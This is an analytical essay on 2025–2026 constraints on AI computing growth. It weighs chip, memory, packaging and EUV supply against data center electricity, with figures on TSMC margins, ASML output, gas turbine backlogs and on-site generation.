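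Data center construction was behind schedule in 2026. Bryant cites the market intelligence firm Currence, which found that half of the large data center projects announced for the year had yet to break ground. The research firm BloombergNEF found that developers who had never built a data center were responsible for almost half of the planned American capacity. One developer, SB Energy, had contracts for 8.8 GW of computing projects but no data center in operation.

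These figures are good evidence that announcements far exceed construction. They are weaker evidence of an electricity shortage, because a project can also stall for lack of a permit, a loan or enough electricians. Oracle's Project Jupiter in New Mexico had trouble getting permission for a natural gas pipeline. Whether that counts as a power shortage depends on the definition, but more power plants elsewhere wouldn't have fixed it.

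Cooling may also explain some of the missing capacity. *AI data centers delays push inference chips into existing sites* (Anthony, 2026) reports that the chip company SambaNova, arguing that new AI data centers take too long to build, was selling air-cooled racks for telecom companies' and data center landlords' existing buildings. If there is a market for these racks, some buildings have spare electricity but can't take Nvidia's liquid-cooled racks, which draw over 100 kilowatts each. SambaNova benefits from that argument, as does the technology reseller SHI International. *Edge inference hits power and cooling limits, not GPU supply* (Anthony, 2026) reports from the same conference in November that an SHI executive named power, cooling and networking as the limits, rather than the supply of GPUs.

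### What chip and memory prices show

Companies can exaggerate a shortage more easily than they can exaggerate prices. If power had been the only limit in 2026, an extra chip would have been worth almost nothing to its buyer, and chip companies would have had trouble keeping their prices up. TSMC's gross margin, the share of sales left after the cost of making the product, is a reasonable way to check whether they did. TSMC gives quarterly figures in *Q3 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2025) and in its calls for Q1 and Q2 2026. Zheng reports the latest figure.

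| Quarter | TSMC's gross margin |
| --- | --- |
| Q2 2025 | 58.6% |
| Q3 2025 | 59.5% |
| Q4 2025 | 62.3% |
| Q1 2026 | 66.2% |
| Q2 2026 | 67.7% |
| Q3 2026 | 66.4% |

For comparison, the margin for all of 2024 was 56.1%, according to SemiWiki, and in January 2026 TSMC's chief financial officer still gave "56% and higher" as the long-term goal.

Between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, TSMC's manufacturing cost per dollar of sales fell from 41.4 cents to 32.3 cents. A 28% rise in the average wafer price would explain this if the cost per wafer hadn't changed, and a 22% fall in the cost per wafer would explain it if prices hadn't. The actual cause is surely a mixture of the two. TSMC attributed a small rise in its gross margin in late 2025 to lower costs and fuller factories, but fuller factories are also a sign of strong demand.

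The margin covers everything that TSMC makes, including phone chips and ordinary processors, and AI accelerators brought in less than a fifth of its revenue in 2025. But it probably understates the scarcity of AI chips, because TSMC charges less than customers would pay. The chief financial officer called its pricing "strategic, not opportunistic." The margin's small decline in the third quarter of 2026 doesn't look like the start of a glut. TSMC expected another slight decline in the fourth quarter because of the costs of expansion, namely starting up its newest process and running factories abroad.

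Memory is the clearest case. In February 2026, Amazon planned to spend $200 billion that year. By July it had raised the plan to $220 billion because memory and other components cost more, so it was paying 10% more for roughly the same things. The budget also covers robots and satellites (D'Innocenzio, 2026, *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*), so the price of the servers alone must have gone up by more than 10%.

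Amazon could have bought fewer servers, and would have if it had nowhere to plug them in. It buys servers only a few months before it needs them, so most of the expensive memory was presumably for buildings that were nearly ready. Amazon may still have wanted more power than it had, but enough buyers had powered buildings to use up the world's memory and bid up its price. That couldn't have happened if power had been the only thing in short supply.

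The rise in the value of old H100s up to March 2026 supports the same conclusion. BloombergNEF suggested in the autumn that companies could replace older chips with more efficient ones while they waited for new sites. Bryant objects that this would mean buying even more of the expensive new chips.

I doubt that hoarding accounts for much of the rise in memory prices. Some companies probably do buy chips they can't use yet for fear of not getting any later, which could keep chip prices high even in a power shortage. But accelerators go out of date quickly and each costs as much as a car, so few companies would want to keep many in storage.

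### What electricity prices show

PJM, which runs the largest American grid market, holds auctions to pay power plants in advance for being available when demand peaks. Auction prices rose steeply in 2024 and 2025. People often cite the increase as proof that AI has run out of power, because PJM's territory includes Northern Virginia's data centers.

They show that PJM expects generation to be tight at peak hours across a whole region. They can't show whether a particular data center is waiting for a substation, and a site that can't get connected doesn't pay the auction price at all. The sums are also small by the standards of AI. At an illustrative price of $300 per megawatt per day, a 1 GW data center would pay

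1,000 MW × $300 × 365 days ≈ $110 million a year

or about 1% of the $10–12 billion that an AI cloud earns from a gigawatt. Capacity prices can become a serious burden for households long before they change any AI company's plans.

The prices companies pay to avoid waiting for the grid are better evidence. Bryant reports that Caterpillar and Bloom Energy, which make equipment for generating power on site, were accumulating orders in the autumn of 2026. Buyers wouldn't choose this more expensive power if a grid connection were available in time, so power still had a positive shadow price. Bryant also mentions salaries of $750,000 for top electricians, but these are a sign of a shortage of people who can finish a building, not of power.

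According to Bryant, SpaceX was still renting out computing at extremely high prices in the autumn, but those prices cover both the chip and its power.

Comparing AWS's growth in power capacity and sales gives another rough check. Amazon says AWS added 3.9 GW of power in 2025, and Fortune (2026) reported in July that AWS was still on pace to double its 2025 power capacity by the end of 2027. Doubling in two years means growing by 41% a year, which is close to the growth in AWS sales. Sales grew by 39.3% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, and Jassy expects about 40% in each of the next two years.

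The similarity is consistent with the idea that power limits how fast Amazon can expand its computing, but it would also appear if Amazon had ordered power to match the chips it expected to get. Weak demand wasn't holding AWS back. *Amazon earnings preview* (Bishop, 2026) reports that customers had already booked AWS's capacity for the rest of 2026 and most of 2027.

Money may run short next. Amazon spent $42.4 billion more than it took in over the twelve months to September 2026, and its shares fell 7% after it reported its results. It still kept its spending plan at $220 billion, so investors' worries about money had not yet limited what it built.

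### Which limit, and when

From 2023 to the spring of 2024, chips limited the growth of AI computing nearly everywhere. Musk and Zuckerberg both said so while also warning about electricity, and xAI was still waiting for chips in April 2024.

The rest of 2024 and the first months of 2025 are harder to judge. Chips were getting easier to buy, and anyone who wanted a gigawatt in one place already had trouble getting the power. Chips were probably still the tighter limit for most buyers, but the evidence is limited.

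In the second half of 2025, a shortage of buildings with power limited Microsoft more than the supply of chips did, and the same was probably true of Amazon. The industry's claim that electricity had overtaken chips as the bottleneck holds up best in this period, but only for the United States. Even there, it is much clearer that buildings with power were scarce than that power plants were. Chinese companies had plenty of electricity but too few good chips.

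The supply of chips and memory tightened during the first half of 2026. TSMC's margin rose by almost four percentage points in a single quarter, memory became expensive enough to change Amazon's budget, and old accelerators kept their value. Power was still hard to get, and companies kept paying extra for it, but by the summer chips and memory were probably the tighter limit worldwide.

By late 2026 the bottleneck depended on the company. A developer with a half-finished site needed power and a building, while a smaller business that rented its computing was more likely to notice the price of chips. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Chamath says power is the real bottleneck in AI, not chips* (2026) reports that on November 1 the investor Chamath Palihapitiya called power "THE binding constraint." He was replying to Musk, who had just said that the Colossus 2 data center would have about 1.2 million of Nvidia's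 Blackwell chips by the end of the year. If they were all B300s, they would draw about 1.7 GW at full load, not counting cooling and other equipment. Musk has warned about electricity the longest, but if he manages to switch on all the chips, he will have had less trouble getting it than almost anyone else.

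## How quickly can chip, memory and packaging capacity grow?

AI chip production can keep growing fast through 2027, because chipmakers are already building and equipping the factories for it. After that, growth will increasingly depend on ASML, the only maker of EUV machines. ASML plans to raise its output by about 30% a year, while the computing power of the AI chips sold has been growing about 2.5-fold a year. Better chip designs account for only part of that growth.

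### Processors

TSMC's rivals Samsung and Intel also run leading-edge fabs (factories that use the most advanced manufacturing processes), but have won little of the AI business so far.

TSMC names its processes after sizes in nanometers, and a lower number means a newer process. The newest in volume production, N2, brought in 8% of the company's wafer revenue in the third quarter of 2026, compared with 33% for N3. TSMC expects its N2 capacity to more than double in 2027, according to a Chinese transcript of its October earnings call in Zhang's *台积电法说会*.

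The expansion of N3 is more unusual. TrendForce's *TSMC N3 Tightens on AI Demand* (2026) reports that TSMC historically added no capacity to a process once it had reached its target. This practice avoids opening a fab just as the company's best customers move to the next process. TSMC is now making an exception, with new N3 fabs in Taiwan, Arizona and Japan. It is also converting equipment from the 5 nm generation to N3, which is quicker than building a fab but reduces capacity for chips such as Nvidia's B300, which is made on a version of the 5 nm process.

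In July TSMC raised its 2026 investment budget to $60–64 billion, from $52–56 billion in January. It normally works on four or five new fabs at a time, but by October it was building or equipping about 20, according to Zhang's *台积电Q3净利润7631亿元新台币超预期*. Analysts' forecasts for 2027 in the same article average $75 billion, and the bank UBS expects $90 billion, so investment would grow by 21–45% in a year.

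Wei says TSMC takes five to seven years to develop a new process, build the capacity and reach high volume. Much of that time goes into development, which TSMC does only once for each process. Adding a fab for an existing process takes less time, though how much less depends on where TSMC builds it.

### Building in Taiwan and in Arizona

TSMC's Arizona site is the best-documented case of a leading-edge fab outside Taiwan. Most of the Arizona milestones below come from GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026) and Chen's *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (2026). The date for the Taichung plant comes from TweakTown's *TSMC begins work on 'world's most advanced' chip fab*.

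| TSMC fab | Start of construction | Volume production | Time between them |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Arizona, first | 2021 | Late 2024 | 3–4 years |
| Arizona, second | 2022 | Third quarter of 2027 (planned) | More than 4½ years |
| Arizona, third | Spring 2025 | By the end of the decade (planned) | Up to about 5 years |
| Taichung, A14 process | Late 2025 | 2028 (planned) | 2–3 years |
| Tainan, latest N3 fab | Announced October 2026 | First half of 2028 (planned) | 15–20 months from the announcement |

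Taiwan is faster, but probably by less than the table suggests. The Taiwanese dates are plans and could slip, as they did for the second Arizona fab, where TSMC (2022) first expected to start production in 2026. The new Tainan fab may also have a head start, if TSMC had already prepared the site for something else.

Part of the Arizona delay was TSMC's choice. The company had at one point postponed its second fab there until 2028. Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Fab 2 in Arizona to begin mass production* (2026) reports that TSMC brought the date forward in January 2026 because American customers wanted their chips sooner. TSMC completed the structure in 2025 but didn't plan to move equipment in until the last quarter of 2026. Arizona also had few workers who knew how to install chipmaking equipment, and in 2023 TSMC blamed that shortage for delays at the first fab.

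Once the equipment is in, engineers have to connect and calibrate it and then raise the yield, the share of chips that work. A leading-edge wafer goes through something like a thousand steps. If each step had a 0.1% chance of ruining a chip, only 37% of the chips would survive:

0.999^1000 ≈ 0.37

If each of 1,000 manufacturing steps had a 0.01% chance of ruining a chip, about 90% of chips would survive. Engineers find most causes of defects by running wafers through the line and examining the results, and each wafer takes months. Customers also have to test their own designs on a new line before they can rely on it. According to the City of Phoenix, yields at TSMC's first Arizona fab are comparable to those in Taiwan, so the company has shown that it can control defects abroad.

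The third Arizona fab could open earlier than the official target. Chen reports that its equipment is due to arrive in September 2027. The plan for the second fab allows less than a year between the arrival of the first equipment and volume production, and on the same schedule the third fab would be running in 2028. But it may well take longer, because it will use newer processes that nobody has yet run in Arizona.

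TSMC broke ground on its fifth Arizona fab on December 4, 2026, and gave no production date. It has committed $265 billion to the site. NIST (2026), the US standards agency, counts 12 fabs and packaging plants in that commitment, an average of about $22 billion each. If the fifth fab takes as long as the earlier ones did, it is unlikely to add much to chip supply before 2030.

### Taking wafers from phones and computers

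AI chip designers can also get more wafers without a new fab by outbidding other customers. High-performance computing, a category that includes accelerators, PC and server processors and network chips, brought in 68% of TSMC's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, while smartphones brought in 21%.

If TSMC gave high-performance computing all the capacity that phone makers use, the capacity for high-performance computing could grow by about 31%. That would cover three and a half months of growth if computing power grows 2.5-fold a year. In practice it would last somewhat longer, because part of that growth comes from better chips rather than more wafers.

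Accelerators alone have more room to grow. They made up less than a fifth of TSMC's revenue in 2025. Suppose their share has since reached a quarter. Taking all the phone capacity would then raise it to 46%, an 84% increase, and taking wafers from PC processors would add to that. But AI companies also want many of the other chips in the category. Wei says AI agents have revived demand for ordinary processors in data centers, and TSMC now has to divide its leading-edge wafers between those and accelerators.

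TSMC is also unlikely to abandon its phone customers. Apple expects to get more than 100 million chips from the first Arizona fab in 2026, and Wei says he doesn't want to squeeze customers out of the market. Expensive components are already squeezing some of them, though, and TSMC sees weak demand for cheaper consumer devices. Any capacity AI takes from phones and PCs is a one-time gain.

### EUV machines

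New leading-edge fabs and the newest memory fabs need EUV machines. ASML can make about 65 standard EUV machines in 2026 and plans to increase that by 30% for 2027, to about 85 (ASML, 2026). Gore-Langton (2026) reports in *ASML posts record quarter as AI demand outpaces expansion plans* that ASML was considering another 30% increase for 2028, to about 110.

ASML now says that its planned capacity for 2027 and 2028 won't fully meet demand and that it is looking for ways to add more (Evertiq, *ASML expects demand to outstrip supply in 2027 and 2028*, 2026). Some of its customers are trying to secure orders for 2030 (Shilov, *ASML reports record quarter, vows to expand capacity*, 2026). TSMC's chief financial officer said in July that he foresaw no bottlenecks to the company's expansion. In October he acknowledged that equipment was in short supply, but said TSMC had made arrangements with its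 suppliers well in advance.

It is hard to build more of the machines quickly because of how they produce and steer light. A laser hits tiny droplets of molten tin about 50,000 times a second, and the hot tin gives off extreme ultraviolet light. Air and glass absorb this light, so the machine works in a vacuum and uses mirrors instead of lenses. Only the German company Zeiss supplies the mirrors, which it has to polish to within a fraction of a nanometer. Another German company, Trumpf, supplies the laser. Neither company can expand quickly, because each needs specialized equipment and people with years of training.

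Suppliers, rather than factory space, probably limit how fast ASML can expand. According to Statementdog's *艾司摩爾 (ASML) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026), ASML told analysts in July that its expansion plans for 2027 and 2028 fit into its existing factories, and that it would work with its suppliers if demand rose further.

Chipmakers can get more out of their existing machines by buying upgrades, and ASML reports strong demand for these upgrades. ASML also sells a newer "high-NA" EUV machine that prints finer details, but TSMC doesn't plan to use it until 2030, so its expansion until then depends on the standard model.

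### From EUV machines to gigawatts

The estimate below converts a number of EUV machines into gigawatts of accelerators. It assumes a chip like the B300, with two processor dies and eight stacks of memory, but made on a 3 nm process. As before, a gigawatt powers 286,000 accelerators. The other assumptions are illustrative round numbers.

| Step | Assumptions | Needed for 1 GW of accelerators |
| --- | --- | --- |
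| Processor wafers | 60 dies per wafer, of which 60% work; half as many wafers again for server processors and network chips | 24,000 wafers |
| Memory wafers | 12 memory dies per stack; 300 usable dies per wafer | 92,000 wafers |
| EUV exposures | 20 per processor wafer, 5 per memory wafer | 930,000 exposures |
| EUV machines | 100 exposures an hour, 80% of the year | 1.3 machines for a year |

On these assumptions, the 65 machines that ASML can make in 2026 could produce 49 GW of accelerators a year if they were used for nothing else. Memory accounts for about half of the exposures because it needs many more wafers.

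A rougher estimate from actual production gives a lower figure. When Musk announced a chip factory project in March 2026, he put the industry's output at 20 GW a year, according to Built In's *What Is Elon Musk’s Terafab Project?*. That agrees with Epoch AI's data, which show that about two-thirds of the 30 GW sold by the end of 2025 was sold that year. If 300 EUV machines were running that year and spent a fifth of their time on AI chips, the equivalent of 60 machines produced 20 GW, or three machines per gigawatt. Older machines are slower, and fabs also use machine time on test wafers and repeated exposures, so three is probably more accurate than 1.3. At that rate, 65 machines could produce about 22 GW a year.

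EUV machines work for many years, so each year's new machines add to those fabs already have. Chip production could keep rising even if ASML's output stayed flat. ASML plans to make about 260 machines from 2026 through 2028. If half of them made AI chips, they would add between 43 and 98 GW to the 20 GW produced in 2025, for a total of 63 to 118 GW a year. If production doubled every year instead, it would reach 160 GW in 2028.

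The limited supply of EUV machines is therefore likely to slow the growth of AI chip production before the end of 2028, but not to stop it. The slowdown could come earlier, since a machine takes months to install, or later, if chipmakers shift more machine time from phone chips to AI chips.

Processor wafers look less scarce. TSMC says its Arizona site will make tens of thousands of wafers a month. Under the table's assumptions, even 20,000 a month would be enough for 10 GW of accelerators a year if every wafer were used for AI.

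### High-bandwidth memory

The three companies that produce HBM make it on the same kind of wafers as ordinary computer memory, so in the short run more HBM means less memory for everything else. A gigabyte of HBM takes up roughly three times as much wafer as ordinary memory, because each die needs room for thousands of vertical connections and a wider data link. Stacking also causes losses. If each of the 12 dies in a stack had a 2% chance of failing during assembly, 22% of the stacks would be faulty.

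Suppose a memory maker moves 20 of every 100 wafers from ordinary memory to HBM. Its output of ordinary memory falls by 20%, and the HBM replaces only a third of the lost gigabytes, so total output falls by 13%. Demand from AI can therefore cause a shortage of memory for phones and PCs even if no fab closes. But once ordinary memory becomes expensive too, memory makers have less reason to move more wafers to HBM. Growth then requires new fabs or newer processes that fit more memory on each wafer.

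The shortage has led memory makers to invest in both HBM and ordinary memory. According to Statementdog's summary of ASML's July call, an analyst put the growth of ASML's memory business at 75%. ASML attributed the growth to expansion in both types of memory and to newer processes that use more EUV layers.

Memory output will grow much less than 75%. Some of the new equipment replaces older steps, and a process with more EUV layers needs more machine time per wafer. Equipment bought in 2026 will also produce little until 2027 or later, because memory fabs have the same installation and yield problems as TSMC's. The companies do have the money to expand, and Wei said in July that he envied one memory maker's gross margin of 86%.

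### Advanced packaging

Wei said in July 2026 that packaging capacity was so tight that it limited the growth of TSMC's customers. He welcomed EMIB-T, a competing packaging technology from Intel, because it would let TSMC sell more processor wafers. Companies rarely welcome a competitor's product, so this is convincing evidence of a shortage.

TSMC is by far the largest supplier of advanced packaging for AI chips. Statementdog's *台積電 ADR (TSM) 2025 Q4 法說會逐字稿* reports that packaging made up slightly over 10% of TSMC's revenue in 2025. In 2026 TSMC is spending 10–20% of its investment budget, or about $6–13 billion, on packaging, testing, mask making and some smaller items. The 13 plants it is building in Taiwan include packaging plants.

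Packages are also getting bigger, which uses up capacity. The industry measures them in reticles. One reticle is the largest area that a lithography machine can print at once, about 8.6 square centimeters, and a wafer has the area of about 82. At most 16 of the five-reticle packages that TSMC now mass-produces fit on a wafer, and at most five of the 14-reticle packages it is developing would fit. The real numbers are lower, because rectangles leave unused space around the edge of a circle. Bigger packages hold more computing power, which partly makes up for fitting fewer on a wafer, but they also waste more space at the edge. TSMC is working on a method called CoPoS that uses rectangular panels instead of round wafers.

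If we assume, for illustration, 14 accelerators per packaging wafer, a gigawatt of B300s needs about 20,000 wafers, and the industry's 20 GW in 2025 would have needed about 400,000.

New packaging capacity should arrive sooner than new fabs, because packaging doesn't need EUV machines and its features are much larger. TSMC began early work on its first Arizona packaging plant in 2026, and two such plants will reportedly open by 2028, according to Electronics360's *TSMC to build 5 more Arizona fabs* (2026). That is about two years, less than half the time the second Arizona fab is taking. The packaging shortage will therefore probably ease before the shortage of EUV machines.

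### Why chipmakers hold back

TSMC could in principle have ordered more equipment earlier to meet customers' demand for chips. It didn't because it would bear most of the loss if the demand failed to appear. Most of a fab's cost is in its buildings and machines, which the owner has to pay for even when the fab is idle. The plant in Taichung reportedly costs $48.5 billion, although that may cover more than one of the four fabs that TrendForce says TSMC plans there.

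Suppose, for illustration, that an extra fab costs $5 billion a year whether or not it runs, and that it earns $8 billion a year before that cost if it is full. If it would otherwise stand empty, TSMC should build it only if

probability that the fab is full > 5 ÷ 8 = 62.5%

A cloud company would like TSMC to build the fab even if the probability of sufficient demand were 20%, because the company gets the chips if it needs them and pays nothing if it doesn't. Both companies are acting sensibly, but the cloud company will always think that TSMC is building too little. It could make TSMC more willing to build by paying for the capacity in advance.

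Wei also has reason to discount what customers tell him. He said in July that he believed every one of them, but added, "You put all the truth together, it's not a truth." If five cloud companies each expect to win 30% of a market, together they will ask for enough chips to supply 150% of it.

Earlier booms explain some of the caution. Chipmakers expanded during the pandemic, when people bought many new computers and phones. Demand then fell, and memory prices collapsed in 2022 and 2023. SK Hynix and Micron made heavy losses, and all three large memory makers cut production. TSMC announced a three-year investment plan in 2021, near the height of the boom. When an analyst asked for a similar plan in July 2026, TSMC's chief financial officer said only that spending over the next three years would be much higher than over the past three.

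TSMC also considers how many chips its customers can power when it plans capacity. By October it had questioned the cloud companies and also sent its own teams to check construction and power supply at American data centers. It reported that the cloud companies were well prepared. If the teams had found many sites without power, TSMC would presumably have invested less. A power shortage can therefore reduce the supply of chips a few years later, and an observer at that point might wrongly conclude that chips had been the limit from the start.

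TSMC has become less cautious during 2026. It raised its budget and made an exception to its usual practice for N3, and Wei said in October that he did not intend to leave business to others. He may now worry more about losing customers to Samsung or Intel than about having empty fabs.

### Terafab

Elon Musk thinks existing chipmakers are expanding too slowly. In March 2026 he announced Terafab, a project of his companies SpaceX, Tesla and xAI to make one terawatt (1,000 GW) of computing hardware a year, 50 times his figure for the whole industry's output. The project was to begin with an "advanced technology fab" in Austin, Texas (Carlson and Grush, 2026, *Musk says Tesla, SpaceX, xAI chip project to kick off in Texas*). Engineers there would design, make and test chips in one building so that they could correct mistakes faster.

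*Everything’s bigger in Texas* (Hong, 2026) reports that by August the plan included a $16.8 billion factory in Texas, five times the size of the world's largest existing building. *Elon Musk's massive Terafab chip-making facility starts to take shape* (Tom's Hardware) gives its floor space as 100 million square feet, or about nine square kilometers. *Tesla and SpaceX Terafab* (Alex, 2026) gives a target of 2027 for test chips, a timeline that runs to 2028 and an eventual cost of $119 billion, but it appeared in a local weekly in Charlotte, so those figures need better confirmation.

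The funding is too small for the goal of a terawatt a year. TSMC's Arizona plants cost about $22 billion each on average, so $16.8 billion would pay for less than one. Even $119 billion is under half of what TSMC is spending in Arizona. The supply of EUV machines is a more serious problem. At 1.3 to 3 machines per gigawatt, a terawatt a year would take 1,300 to 3,000 machines, which is 12 to 27 years of ASML's output at the rate it might reach in 2028.

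Musk's companies have built data centers unusually fast and may be able to do the same with a factory building. But a finished building is of little use on its own, as the second Arizona fab shows. A new entrant also needs a manufacturing process, which takes years to develop, and engineers who can raise its yield. Wei argues that newcomers have no shortcuts. He is talking about a possible competitor, but the history of TSMC's own fabs supports him.

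In October, TSMC confirmed that the two sides were negotiating. *TSMC breaks silence on Musk's Terafab* (Chen, 2026) describes the statement as the first public confirmation. Wei said that cooperation could take various forms, but that TSMC would have to run the fab. TSMC was also considering Texas for its own expansion.

Terafab has not yet shown that a newcomer can make advanced chips faster than TSMC, and the talks suggest that Musk may doubt that one can. An agreement could still help capacity grow faster if Musk provided a building and money while TSMC provided the process and the engineers. They would also need EUV machines from ASML, which already has more orders than it can fill.

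## How quickly can electricity supply for data centers grow?

A data center can get power within about two years if its owner pays extra for small generators, fuel cells or solar panels with batteries, or agrees to use less electricity at peak hours. Traditional sources are much slower. Makers of large gas turbines have already sold most of their output until about 2030, and in the United States new reactors and long transmission lines take more than ten years.

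The table compares these sources, with a leading-edge fab for reference. Lead times run from the decision to build until the first power, and costs exclude fuel. Several entries are rough estimates, especially the yearly total for small turbines and engines.

| Source | Lead time | Cost per kilowatt | Capacity that suppliers can add |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Large gas turbines | 5–7 years | Up to $2,800 | 60–70 GW a year worldwide |
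| Small turbines and engines | 1–3 years | $1,700–2,000 | Perhaps 10–20 GW a year worldwide |
| Fuel cells | Under 1 year | $3,000–4,000 | About 2 GW a year |
| Solar with batteries | About 2 years | About $8,000 for steady supply | 5–10 GW a year of steady supply in the US |
| Restarted reactors | 3–4 years | About $1,900 | About 2.3 GW in total in the US |
| New reactors | 10–15 years | About $16,000 | Almost nothing in the US before 2030 |
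| Long transmission lines | 10–20 years | Depends on distance | About 3 GW per line |
| Leading-edge fab | 2–5 years | About $2,200 per kilowatt of yearly chip output | 11–25 GW of extra chip output each year |

The fab's cost per GW assumes that a $22 billion plant makes processors for about 10 GW of accelerators a year. That cost is similar to a gas plant's, but the fab makes processors for another 10 GW or so each year, while a power plant adds its capacity only once. The last entry in the fab row assumes that half of the EUV machines ASML makes in 2026 are used for AI chips.

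### The wait for large turbines

A gas turbine compresses air, burns gas in it and uses the hot exhaust to spin blades that drive a generator. A combined-cycle plant also uses the leftover heat to make steam, which drives a second turbine. This design turns about 60% of the fuel's energy into electricity, compared with about 40% for a gas turbine alone, so utilities prefer it for plants that run most of the time.

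GE Vernova, Siemens Energy and Mitsubishi Heavy Industries have taken about 90% of orders for heavy-duty gas turbines since 2015, according to Argus Media. Their position in mid-2026 was as follows.

| Company | Turbines on order | Current sales or output | Expansion plan | Delivery of new orders |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GE Vernova | 53 GW, plus 63 GW of reservations | 20 GW a year from the third quarter of 2026 | 24 GW a year in 2028, 30 GW in 2030 | 2031 |
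| Siemens Energy | 69 GW | 15–16 GW in 2026 | 43% more large turbines in 2027, 25% more medium ones by 2028 | 2029–2031 |
| Mitsubishi | About 35 GW | 16 GW sold in fiscal 2025 | Double the 2024 capacity | 2028–2030 |

The GE Vernova figures come from Turbomachinery Magazine's *GE Vernova's Gas Turbine Backlog Hits 116 GW* (2026), except the delivery date, which comes from Jaffe's *Natural gas turbine manufacturers see order backlog grow as worldwide demand soars* (2026). Most of the other figures come from Utility Dive.

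GE Vernova's orders and reservations rose from 55 GW in mid-2025, according to the company, to 116 GW a year later. In the second quarter of 2026 it signed contracts for 20 GW and shipped 3 GW. ServerNews' *Портфолио заказаов GE Vernova достигло $197 млрд* (2026) reports that by November the company expected to have at least 130 GW under contract at the end of the year.

If GE Vernova raises its output steadily from 20 to 30 GW a year, it will ship about 113 GW between July 2026 and the end of 2030. That is nearly the 116 GW it had under contract, which explains why a new customer has to wait until 2031. But more than half of the 116 GW is reserved by customers who have secured a place in the factory's schedule and not yet ordered turbines. If some of them drop out, others will get their turbines sooner.

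Siemens Energy's lead times are less clear. The company told analysts in August that they were three years or more. Jendrischik (2026), in *Siemens und Siemens Energy*, cites a German newspaper's estimate that a turbine ordered in November would be delivered in 2030 or 2031. Lead times may have grown between August and November, and they probably differ between large and medium turbines.

The turbine is only part of a power plant, and the builder still has to install it and connect it to the grid and a gas pipeline. In April 2026, the energy consultancy Wood Mackenzie estimated lead times at six years. It counted 110 GW of orders worldwide at the end of 2025, while manufacturers could produce 60–70 GW a year.

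Data centers will get only part of that capacity. About 20% of the roughly 100 companies buying gas equipment from GE Vernova operate data centers, according to ServerNews, though their share of the gigawatts could be larger. A Mitsubishi executive told S&P Global that Saudi Arabia orders more gas turbines than any country except the United States. Wood Mackenzie's *Supply chain bottlenecks threaten US data centre power ambitions* estimated in August 2025 that only about 10 GW of turbines a year were going into service in the United States, where 14 large utilities had committed to serve 64 GW of new demand.

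### Why turbine makers expand slowly

GE Vernova plans to grow from 20 GW a year in 2026 to 30 GW a year in 2030, or about 11% annually. ASML plans annual growth of about 30% for EUV machines, and the power that data centers need has been roughly doubling each year.

Turbine makers have customers who would pay for faster growth. Wood Mackenzie expects turbines to cost $600 per kilowatt by the end of 2027, almost three times the 2019 price. A gigawatt of turbines would then cost $600 million, which an AI cloud earns from a gigawatt of computing in about three weeks. So a turbine maker could charge much more and still find buyers among AI companies. GE Vernova's average price per kilowatt will already be almost 50% higher in 2026 than in 2025.

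But turbine factories have to pay for themselves over decades, and manufacturers remember how orders for large turbines collapsed after their last expansion. In the 2010s, wind and solar power became cheaper and electricity demand in rich countries stopped growing. In 2017 General Electric, GE Vernova's former parent company, announced 12,000 job cuts in its power business, and Siemens also made large cuts that year.

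The makers can't be sure that this boom will last either. Wood Mackenzie expects turbine orders to peak in 2026. GE Vernova's chief executive, Scott Strazik, says the boom is at an early stage, and the company is already more than half booked for 2031. Even so, he told analysts that he needed more time to say when customers would sign for 2032. Jaffe reports that a BNP Paribas analyst said GE Vernova would expand to 30 GW only if it got enough firm orders.

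Mitsubishi first planned to raise its gas turbine manufacturing capacity by 30%, then decided to double it because demand was growing too fast (Flin, 2025, *Mitsubishi to double manufacturing capacity of gas turbines*). In August 2026 its chief financial officer cautioned that doubling capacity did not mean the company would immediately try to book twice as many orders.

This caution isn't due to a shortage of money. Windkraft-Journal's *Alle Finanzziele erreicht* (2026) reports that Siemens Energy had free cash flow of €8.8 billion before tax in its 2026 fiscal year and announced an additional share buyback of up to €9 billion. Returning money to shareholders that could have been spent on factories suggests that the company either doubts demand will last or can't expand much faster at any price.

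There is some evidence that Siemens Energy can't increase gas turbine production any faster in the short term. Its chief executive, Christian Bruch, told Reuters in June that the company had already done everything it could in that time frame, Jendrischik reports. According to Utility Dive, Wood Mackenzie attributes the limits on production to a lack of specialized workers and of parts for the turbine's hot section, including nickel-alloy blades. These blades survive gas hotter than their melting point because air flows through tiny channels inside them. A new foundry for them would need years to get defects under control, much like a new chip fab.

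Turbine makers can still add some capacity without building new factories. GE Vernova had installed about 325 new machines in its existing plants by mid-2026 and expected to reach about 400 by the end of the year. Strazik says that much of the expansion to 30 GW will fit in these plants. Having more turbines in operation would bring the company decades of maintenance income, which gives it a reason to expand even if it expects new orders to fall eventually.

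High prices also attract competitors. South Korea's Doosan Enerbility has overtaken Siemens Energy in the number of gas turbines ordered in the United States, according to ServerNews. Doosan started from a small base, and it probably can't close the gap between supply and demand alone before 2030.

### Generators on site

Aeroderivative turbines and gas engines arrive sooner than larger machines because factories make them in larger numbers and trucks can deliver them nearly complete. GE Vernova took orders for 61 aeroderivative turbines in the second quarter of 2026, or about 2–3 GW at an assumed 30–50 MW each. These machines use more fuel per unit of electricity than a combined-cycle plant, but an AI company can easily afford the extra fuel at current computing prices.

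A site without a grid connection also needs spare generators. Suppose a 1 GW data center buys 20 turbines of 50 MW each, and each works 95% of the time. The chance that all 20 are working at a given moment is

0.95²⁰ ≈ 36%

With 24 turbines, at least 20 would be working 99.4% of the time, so the data center has to buy about 20% more turbines than it needs on an average day. Grids need fewer spares per customer because thousands of plants can back one another up.

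Fuel cells are faster still. They make electricity from natural gas through a chemical reaction, without burning it, so they emit very little of the nitrogen oxides that cause smog. Bloom Energy, the main supplier, promised Oracle in 2025 that it could power an entire data center within 90 days. But Bloom planned to reach only 2 GW of annual manufacturing capacity by the end of 2026, and fuel cells cost about twice as much per kilowatt as small turbines.

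xAI's first Colossus data center, in Memphis, Tennessee, is the best-known case of on-site generation. xAI began installing equipment in an empty appliance factory in 2024 and had its first 100,000 accelerators running after about four months. The local grid could supply only a small part of the power at first. The Tennessee Valley Authority, which supplies the region's electricity, approved 150 MW for the site in November 2024, when the data center was already operating. xAI used rented gas turbines in the meantime, and kept adding more as the site grew.

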